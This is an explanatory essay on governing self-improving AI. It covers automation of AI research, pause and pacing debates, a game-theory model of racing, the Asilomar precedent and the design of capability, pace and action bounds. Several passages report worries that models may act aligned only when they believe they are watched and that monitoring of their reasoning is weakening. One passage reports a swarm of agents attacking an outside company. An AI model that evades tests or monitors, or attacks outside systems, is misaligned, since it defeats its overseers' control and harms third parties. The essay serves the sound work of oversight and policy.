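# Governing self-improving AI through bounds, monitoring, gates, incident response and standards

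## How AI systems came to help build their successors

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. No system yet does this without people. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now hand much of their research and engineering to AI, and new models keep taking on work that earlier ones could not do. Governing the process means setting limits on it, measuring its pace, watching the AI systems that do the work, and making sure that responsible people can still stop it and undo its effects. Where those limits and checks should go depends on which decisions people still make. These are easiest to see by following a company as it builds a model.

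### How a company builds a frontier model

A developer such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) or Google DeepMind (Gemini) starts by gathering an enormous amount of text, code and images and removing what is useless or harmful. It also prepares practice environments, which are small simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, that a model attempts and a script scores.

The next stage is training, in which thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model, called its parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Engineers track its errors with a number called the loss. A full training run is slow and very expensive, so researchers try new methods on small models first and carry over the ones that seem to work. A further phase, post-training, turns the raw predictor into a useful assistant. One post-training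 technique gives the model questions whose answers a program can check, and reinforces the kinds of text that led to correct answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this technique with many recent gains in coding and mathematics.

Next the developer tests what the model can do and whether it could help someone cause serious harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks they can complete on their own, and national government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute study and test advanced models. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires.

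Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Researchers often start using new models before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. So a model may already be helping to build its successor before outsiders have seen it.

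AI agents now do some of the work at every stage before release. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and acting again until it reaches a stopping point. In data preparation, models filter training data and grade answers, which used to require a person. An employee of one frontier developer also told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments. During training, agents help maintain the infrastructure. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the one obscure debugging setting responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic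 merged into its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer was checking proposed changes for bugs before they were merged. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports a similar account from an OpenAI employee, who said the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

Automated AI research is the usual name for AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, with humans directing that work to varying degrees. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, humans still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, although in some projects AI systems already propose and test their own ideas.

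### From Good's machine to today's agents

The idea that machines could design better machines long predates the practice. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The explosion would happen only if each improvement made the next one reasonably easy to find, and experts still disagree about whether each improvement would do so.

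*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a collection of passages on the subject, includes later passages by Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. In 2007 Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself.

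Today's agents work less directly than that. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads source code, and neither can the model, so an agent improves the next model by working on the data, code and training methods that will produce it. Definitions of recursive self-improvement have broadened to include this. The broadest, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, covers both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, even if the gains soon taper off. The AI Security Institute uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed. A company's claim to have reached recursive self-improvement could therefore be true under one definition and false under the other, so it is more informative to ask which decisions people no longer make.

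### One change to a training method, grade by grade

Finding a better learning rate schedule is an ordinary piece of AI research. The learning rate sets how far a model's parameters move at each training step, and the schedule changes that rate during the run. If a different schedule let a model reach the same loss with five per cent less computing, researchers would call the gain a compute multiplier. Five per cent is modest, but such gains accumulate. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Willison (2026), reproduces a prediction that Claude will come to discover them "entirely by itself".

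A researcher who uses a coding assistant still makes all the decisions. They have the idea, design the test, ask a chatbot for a few lines of code and paste them in. Much of the work at Anthropic looked like this between 2023 and 2025.

Once AI carries out tasks, the researcher asks an agent to try the new schedule on a small model. The agent edits the training code, starts the runs, restarts any that crash and returns with a chart. The researcher no longer decides how to do the test. Anthropic places its own engineers at this stage, where they supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

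Once AI proposes experiments, the researcher only tells the agent that training should cost less. The agent lists thirty ideas, including the schedule, and tests the ones it ranks highest. No one at the company chose the schedule or rejected the other ideas, and discarded ideas leave reviewers very little to examine.

Once AI judges results, the agent also decides whether the five per cent saving is real. This is hard to judge because the saving might be luck in a single run, might disappear in a larger model, or might weaken some ability that the loss does not measure. A person still approves the change, but does so based on the agent's summary, and so no longer decides what to believe about the result.

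Once AI decides what enters the next model, the agent writes the schedule into the recipe for the next full training run, and the run begins. No person approves the change first, so the last chance to refuse it is gone. If the resulting model then looks for the next saving in the same way, the process has become a closed loop.

Toner and colleagues order the work in much the same way, as a ladder from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. They add that full automation can come only after AI masters the upper rungs. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two, so clear evidence may arrive only shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI systems take to get from each rung to the next.

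A ladder also makes the list of human jobs look fixed. Some people at the workshop expected an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs a new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Anthropic provides a little evidence for this, since the volume of machine-written code there has made human code review a bottleneck. Others expected AI to take over the remaining human tasks one after another, at an increasing pace. Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

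### How far up the companies are

The evidence that AI systems can carry out tasks is strong. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions involving the most open-ended coding work in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model scored the sessions, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure. It is also a small example of AI judging results.

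There is at least one good demonstration of AI systems proposing experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size. A researcher would therefore want to check that an agent's finding holds at that size before using it in a full training run.

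The evidence that AI systems have good research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. But choosing moments when the human had gone wrong favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about a fifth of the time.

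Salvaggio points to a less favorable result from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave agents the questions behind papers that humans had written but not yet published, and had the human researchers grade the agents' work. The agents could build the experimental setup, but they failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question, and they did not start over when an approach had clearly stopped working. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because only in Anthropic's experiment had someone already chosen a number for the agents to increase.

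Most of the favourable evidence comes from a company with a stake in it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that Anthropic's essay appeared days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the essay's talk of slowing down is sincere. This possible motive is a reason to want someone else to check the figures, though it does not make them wrong.

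### Routine development or self-improvement

If agents do better when someone has fixed the measure of success, it matters who controls that measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, bases its main distinction on this. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and nothing external keeps them fixed. Choosing the learning-rate schedule counts as bounded as long as people fix the test that decides whether the schedule is kept. If the system also rewrites the test, the process is open-ended, even if it picks the same schedule.

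Chen and colleagues ask separately who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, a person audits outcomes and controls deployment, while routine checks are automatic. In a closed loop, no person is involved. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded systems with a human on the loop. They also report that earlier attempts to have models criticise and correct their own reasoning unaided largely failed and sometimes made the answers worse, and that almost every newer system relies on some outside check. These findings are reassuring about the published research but are much weaker evidence about frontier developers because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish.

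*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by what they alter and how long they last. An agent that corrects an answer and forgets the correction has made a local improvement. If it keeps the lesson for later tasks, that is persistent adaptation. The paper calls development recursive only when a change modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes. A cheaper schedule probably doesn't meet that definition, but a new automatic rule for accepting schedules would, though it might look routine to the engineer who approved it.

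The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to make distinctions like these usable by developers and governments. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs its AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a system making itself meaningfully more capable, with the improved version making the further improvements. The new schedule is routine development if it only makes the next model cheaper. The definition begins to apply when the schedule yields a more capable model that then finds savings its predecessor would have missed.

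The second case would be hard to recognise while it was happening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expects many small gains to compound across models, tools and the software connecting agents, with no single breakthrough to mark the change. It adds that nobody has agreed which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Hamza Chaudhry, AI and national security lead at the Future of Life Institute, which supports the project with $875,000, expects a more dramatic change, with recursive self-improvement compressing years of development into days. If he is right, there would be little time to agree on signals once the process was under way.

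### The trouble with "self"

Salvaggio objects to the term itself and asks what the "self" in it is. Every improvement loop relies on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement on a particular task, and a model cannot currently produce equally good signals for every layer of its own construction. Salvaggio argues that a loop with no new input feeds on its own output, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

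The objection gets stronger because companies run the loop. Toner and colleagues list raising money, hiring, and buying or renting computing hardware among the things AI research depends on, and companies do all of these. Anthropic uses Claude to help build another model, which it then sells under the same name, whereas a pianist who practises improves her own playing. Calling this process self-improvement obscures the role of the company, which pays for the training run and could cancel it.

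This seems right about responsibility, but it is less reassuring about risk, because a company can own every chip and sign every approval while its staff understand less and less of what they are approving. Approval is the last step that people give up in the worked example, and by then the agent has already chosen the idea, run the test and decided that the result was sound.

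## Whether to pursue the technology and how to govern it

Whether anyone should pursue recursive self-improvement is a separate question from how to govern the people who do. Suppose the company in the worked example reaches the last stage, where an agent changes the next training run without anyone's approval. One critic might address the first question by saying that nobody should build such a loop. Another might accept the loop and address the second by demanding a record of every change, an outside auditor and a reliable way to stop the run.

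Whether to pursue self-improving AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much good the technology would do, what rivals would do if one developer held back, and how much danger the public will accept. No test of a single model can settle these questions. Decisions about how to govern the technology depend on narrower facts, many of which an engineer can measure, such as how often a monitor misses a forbidden action or how long staff need to halt a run.

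Different people ought to decide whether to pursue the technology and how to govern it. The danger falls on everyone, including people who have never used the product, so there is a strong case for leaving the decision to pursue it to legislatures and negotiations between governments. For now, the companies make that decision themselves by continuing their work. Safety staff, auditors and regulators can settle much of how to govern the technology, because they know the systems. The remedies also differ, since a ban or moratorium stops even careful developers, while conditions on conduct let a developer continue as long as it meets them.

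Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models, so how to build matters as well as whether to build. On this view, the answers affect each other. Discovering that no careful method exists would bear on whether to proceed, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The questions are still separate, because a developer could meet every condition on its conduct and still be building something that most people would refuse if asked.

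### Who wants a halt and who wants conditions

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. The institute acknowledged in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody heeded it. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the institute went further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on AI that substantially exceeds people at essentially every mental task until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

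The institute's demands in 2026 focus on self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel, its policy director, asks countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026). He also wants investment in hardware verification, which checks compliance through the chips themselves, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States. In November two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed a statement against Anthropic. Aguirre said that the company should stop its drive for self-improvement at once and push for laws that bind its competitors too. The institute also funds the Institute for Security and Technology's project on how to govern self-improvement, while campaigning to stop it.

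AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) takes a similar line. The group issued it on 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, with two other civil society organisations, CeSIA and The Future Society, and 22 organisations had signed by 28 September. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe. Their complaint is that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that someone independent verifies. They also ask for:

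- an authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems in internal deployment
- auditors who choose what to test and may publish what they find
- an international capacity to respond to crises, including by shutting systems down.

The signatories welcomed that week's joint call by heads of state and government for AI to stay under human control, but wanted negotiations on thresholds to open immediately. Their position on self-improvement is "not yet", but their statement contains no test for when it has become safe, which is the hardest part to settle.

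Anthropic and OpenAI want to continue development while preparing a way to slow down together. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The following week, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless and until it is safe, and asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

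That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. In November he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Better verification could make a pause feasible, but it would not persuade someone who also thinks a pause is undesirable. Anthropic's essay in June had said that it would be good for the world to have the option of pausing.

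In *How to govern self-improving AI*, James Ginns, Lydia Preston and Malcolm Murray (2026) call a moratorium the obvious response and set it aside only because no agreement is in sight. They propose instead a monitored environment for AI research that outside reviewers can keep frozen.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addresses the staff of these companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work is failing to slow the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model, and he doubts that regulation will arrive in time. He objects to these companies and their current approach, not to building advanced AI, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a kind that is safe by design.

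### The case for acting before any agreement

The argument for working on operational safeguards for self-improving AI treats them as a fallback if development is not halted. A halt protects people only if every leading developer observes it and can verify that the others do. No such agreement is in sight, and development continues in the meantime, so safeguards reduce risk now. The argument is attractive because it does not require anyone to give up on a halt, but some of its steps are weaker than others.

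A pause would need to include everyone mostly because compliance is hard to verify. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Countries took decades to build the verification regimes behind agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who leads. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the company's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

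A permanent ban needs nearly everyone to observe it, but a delay of some months might need only the leading country to act. A developer that stops alone gains the time its rivals need to catch up, plus any time they lose because they can no longer follow its work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. *America First* asks whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could pace progress without anyone else's consent.

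No agreement is in sight, though there has been some movement. Amodei mentions a hotline on which the United States and China are to report AI incidents to each other. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to raise the subject at the two countries' September talks. Altman and Amodei both addressed the UN Security Council that month, in speeches that Bengio found very similar to his own. None of this commits anyone to stop. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own offer in June left all three open. The offer also drew suspicion abroad. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that it came soon after the company's share filing.

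An agreement might also be missing because too few powerful people have demanded one, in which case predicting that none will come makes one less likely. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first. His example also counts against the objection, since a great power did demand an agreement and still didn't get one. The objection applies most to the companies, which cite the lack of an agreement but are among the few parties that could help to make one. Antitrust law limits what they may agree among themselves, but they can still ask for legislation. The objection applies less to Ginns and colleagues, because they have no models to pause.

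Development is continuing, but companies can pause it when they choose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after a swarm of its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. However, companies lack a reason to stay paused while rivals continue. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging.

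Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and tried only to make their own work safe. Bengio is trying to change that fact by appealing to the people the race depends on to leave. His appeal probably has the most leverage now, because a resignation hurts the company less with each task that moves from researchers to AI agents.

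The case that safeguards reduce risk now is strongest for kinds of failure that people have already seen. Ginns and colleagues tested their design on paper against five imagined incidents, each modelled on something AI systems had done in experiments, and concluded that it would have stopped three before they took effect. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt that safeguards will keep working. It argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them in conditions where the models believe nobody is watching. Future tests would then make models look aligned whether or not they were, and slowing down would only give developers more time to collect uninformative results.

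Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has a related worry, and Kahn quotes him as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". So the argument is strongest for the next few model generations. Relying on it for longer assumes that new safeguards will arrive as the old ones stop working.

### Conitzer's game

Whether to pursue recursive self-improvement depends in large part on how rivals respond to one another. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer gives a simple model of this choice. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 from its own project and nothing from the other's. Each project also does expected damage *r* to each party. If both start and the risks add up, each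 party ends with 1 − 2*r*.

| | Neither starts | Only one starts (starter / other) | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | 0 each | 3/4 / −1/4 | 1/2 each |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | 0 each | 1/4 / −3/4 | −1/2 each |
| Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | 0 each | −1/2 / −3/2 | −2 each |
| Risks do not add up, *r* = 3/2 | 0 each | −1/2 / −3/2 | −1/2 each |

When risks add up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does, so each party does better by starting if *r* is below 1. If *r* is below 1/2, this is good for everyone, as in the table's first row. Between 1/2 and 1, the parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma: each still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each loses 1/2. Above 1, starting hurts the starter more than it helps, so a party that understood this would hold back without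 any treaty.

The risks from two projects might not add together, however. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger, and each party gets 1 − *r* if both start. With *r* = 3/2, a party whose rival starts loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by starting too. If the rival holds back, holding back is better. In this game, called a Stag Hunt, both starting and both holding back are stable outcomes. Both sides do better if both hold back, but each needs some confidence that the other will.

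Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either tenant's candles could burn the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles anyway might as well enjoy some too. Their situation is puzzling because not lighting candles seems the natural default. Conitzer's best explanation is that the tenants had always lit tiny candles without harm, and kept the habit when the shops one day sold only very large ones. AI companies may similarly expect one another to press ahead with self-improvement because everyone pressed ahead with less dangerous methods.

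The payoffs also determine how confident a party must be that its rival will hold back. Let *q* be the probability that the rival starts. When risks do not add up, starting yields 1 − *r* in any case, while holding back yields −*rq* on average. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is below 1 − 1/*r*, which is one in three for *r* = 3/2 and nine in ten for *r* = 10. A party should thus need less assurance as the danger grows. A developer that really expected damage ten times its own benefit should hold back even if its rival would probably go ahead, so it is harder for such a developer to justify refusing to hold back until everyone's compliance is verified.

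Amodei could reply that the model gives every project the same *r*. If a careful developer's project is less dangerous than a careless one's, or helps to defend against it, the careful developer may reduce the total danger by finishing first. This is one of the main disagreements between Amodei and his critics, and Conitzer's payoffs cannot settle it because they leave out any such difference between projects.

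Conitzer thinks a second project probably adds some danger, but less than the first. If it adds half as much, the parties are in a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and in a Stag Hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither wants to break it, so inspections that show each side what the other is doing might be enough.

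### When safeguards help the wrong thing along

Some critics think that nobody should build self-improving AI and that safeguards can make building it seem legitimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Tegmark's charge that Anthropic warns the public of extinction while telling prospective investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. On this view, the company's reputation for safety makes the race to self-improvement look respectable.

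Conitzer's payoffs allow a more exact version of the objection. Suppose risks add up, *r* is 3/2 and neither party starts. Then someone invents safeguards that halve *r* to 3/4. Each party now does better by starting, so both start, and each party's payoff falls from 0 to −1/2. The safeguards reduce the risk enough to give each party a reason to start self-improvement, but not enough for both to benefit when both start. If the safeguards had cut *r* to 1/4, both parties would have gained.

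The result is different if both parties are already going ahead, like the tenants with their candles. If the risks are not additive, halving *r* from 3/2 to 3/4 then raises each payoff from −1/2 to 1/4. The objection therefore depends on whether the work would have happened without the safeguards. The AI research that companies already automate clearly would have, so better monitoring of it looks like an unqualified gain. But no company has closed the loop yet, and a persuasive set of safeguards could convince a board or a government to allow it.

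Under a new policy, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Dario Amodei calls this a small first step, and Parekh notes that he proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods would add twelve weeks in total. He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down does not help much if you don't know where the edge is, so you have to stop the car.

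Besides its length, the waiting period Anthropic has described has another problem, which is that it ends on a set date regardless of what has been found by then. If a regime can delay work but cannot refuse it, the decision to go ahead has already been made.

Some proposals do include a power to refuse. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes an earlier plan of Amodei's under which governments could block or reverse the deployment of a model that independent assessors judged too dangerous. That plan was meant to keep dangerous systems off the market, but a model used inside the company to build its successor might never be released, so it matters that the September statement covers internal deployment. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an older scheme for frontier developers, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant research.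 Other developers hear of the result and pause theirs, and work resumes only under certain conditions.

### When the conditions add up to a refusal

Defenders of working on how to govern self-improving AI have a good reply to these objections. Their work can still lead to a decision not to pursue the technology, because development stops if they set the conditions honestly and no procedure can meet them.

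Conitzer saw something like this happen in October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group had to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its leader wanted concrete, achievable conditions. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes.

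Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so widely because people had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, others a system that runs factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people could no longer follow. Hardening computer networks might be enough to prepare for a stronger version of today's AI, but it would do little about a system that nobody understands. So the group could not settle the conditions without first agreeing on what the conditions should prevent, which is part of deciding whether to proceed.

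OpenAI's stated position also amounts to a refusal for now, because Lehane says full self-improvement must first be safe and Kahn quotes the company's admission that it does not "yet know how to safely get all the way" there. Yet the company is also aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions with less human supervision. It can pursue that goal without breaking its promise as long as people remain involved somewhere. The strength of the refusal therefore depends on how "full" is defined, since a company could hand over nearly every decision without reaching full self-improvement.

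The reply also fails if the developer can rewrite the conditions once they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of doing this in 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety framework and, in the institute's words, abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. A conditional "no" is credible only if someone other than the developer controls the conditions and work stays stopped until the evidence exists.

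### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Biologists once moved from asking whether to pursue a technology to asking how to govern it. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No inspectors checked compliance, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

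In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept the pause on a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because they judged that no available containment was good enough. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in June 1976, binding on the research it funded, and relaxed them in later years as the feared accidents did not happen.

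This gives some support to the view that a halt need not wait for verification. But the biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. They asked for a short delay to a narrow set of experiments, in a field with few laboratories, where public funders had great influence and hardly any companies yet had money at stake. Companies competing for customers and investors would probably comply less readily.

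Biologists paused their experiments before they met at Asilomar, so a failure to agree there would have left them on hold, and the people who wanted to resume had to make the case. AI work, by contrast, continues unless people agree to stop it. The biologists also had a definite use for the time. Nobody had a suitably weakened strain of bacteria when the conference met, and Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama spent much of the following year developing one. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason to slow down now, which is in tension with his view that a pause is undesirable.

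Asilomar did less well on the question of who should decide. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, reopened the question of whether to allow the work at all. It asked for a halt to the riskier experiments while a panel of residents, most without scientific training, heard arguments for several months. The panel recommended allowing the research with safeguards somewhat stricter than the national ones.

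## What counts as a safe bound

A safe bound is a stated limit on a self-improving AI's capability, pace or permitted actions that a developer must not pass without stronger safeguards. Such limits apply the idea behind Asilomar's containment rules to AI. Companies usually call them thresholds, and campaigners often call them red lines.

### Capability, pace and action

A bound on capability limits what a model can do before its developer needs better safeguards. The company in the worked example might decide that once an agent can carry out a whole research project, from the first idea about learning rates to a tested schedule, nobody may use it for research until the company can monitor it more closely. A bound on pace limits how fast models improve, whatever the cause. The same company might promise extra safeguards once it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.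 A bound on action limits what an agent may do without approval. The agent might be allowed to try thirty schedules on small models, but only a person could add one to the recipe for the next full training run.

A capability bound can take effect before a model does any damage, because the developer can test the model first, but it works only if the tests reveal what the model can do. A pace bound catches improvements that nobody thought to test for, but a change of pace shows up only over several months, and by then the more capable models exist. An action bound requires no measurement of ability or speed, and engineers can build it into the permissions of the software that agents run on. Its weakness is that it relies on a person to give approval.

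The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, proposed a bound on action in 2024. The participants agreed that an AI system should copy or improve itself only when people have explicitly approved the step and help to carry it out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that such approval is meaningless if the person giving it does not understand the work. It quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits to barely looking at raw code any more. It proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help, and stop the work if those people can't.

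### Four tests of a usable bound

People, preferably including someone outside the company, have to be able to observe when a developer has crossed a bound. The bound also has to give enough warning for safeguards to be ready before the danger arrives, for example through a warning threshold, a lower level at which the developer starts to prepare. It should be hard to game, so that neither a company nor a model can technically comply while the danger grows. Crossing it has to trigger an action specified in advance, because otherwise the company will choose its response when it has the most to lose by stopping.

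Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, borrowed a similar approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under it, a company pairs a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard of protection. If the risk reaches a stated level, the protection must reach a stated level too, and if it can't, the company pauses development or deployment. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing serious steps like pausing.

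The comparison is demanding because nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the youth of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The wording here comes from the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

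| Threshold | What crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
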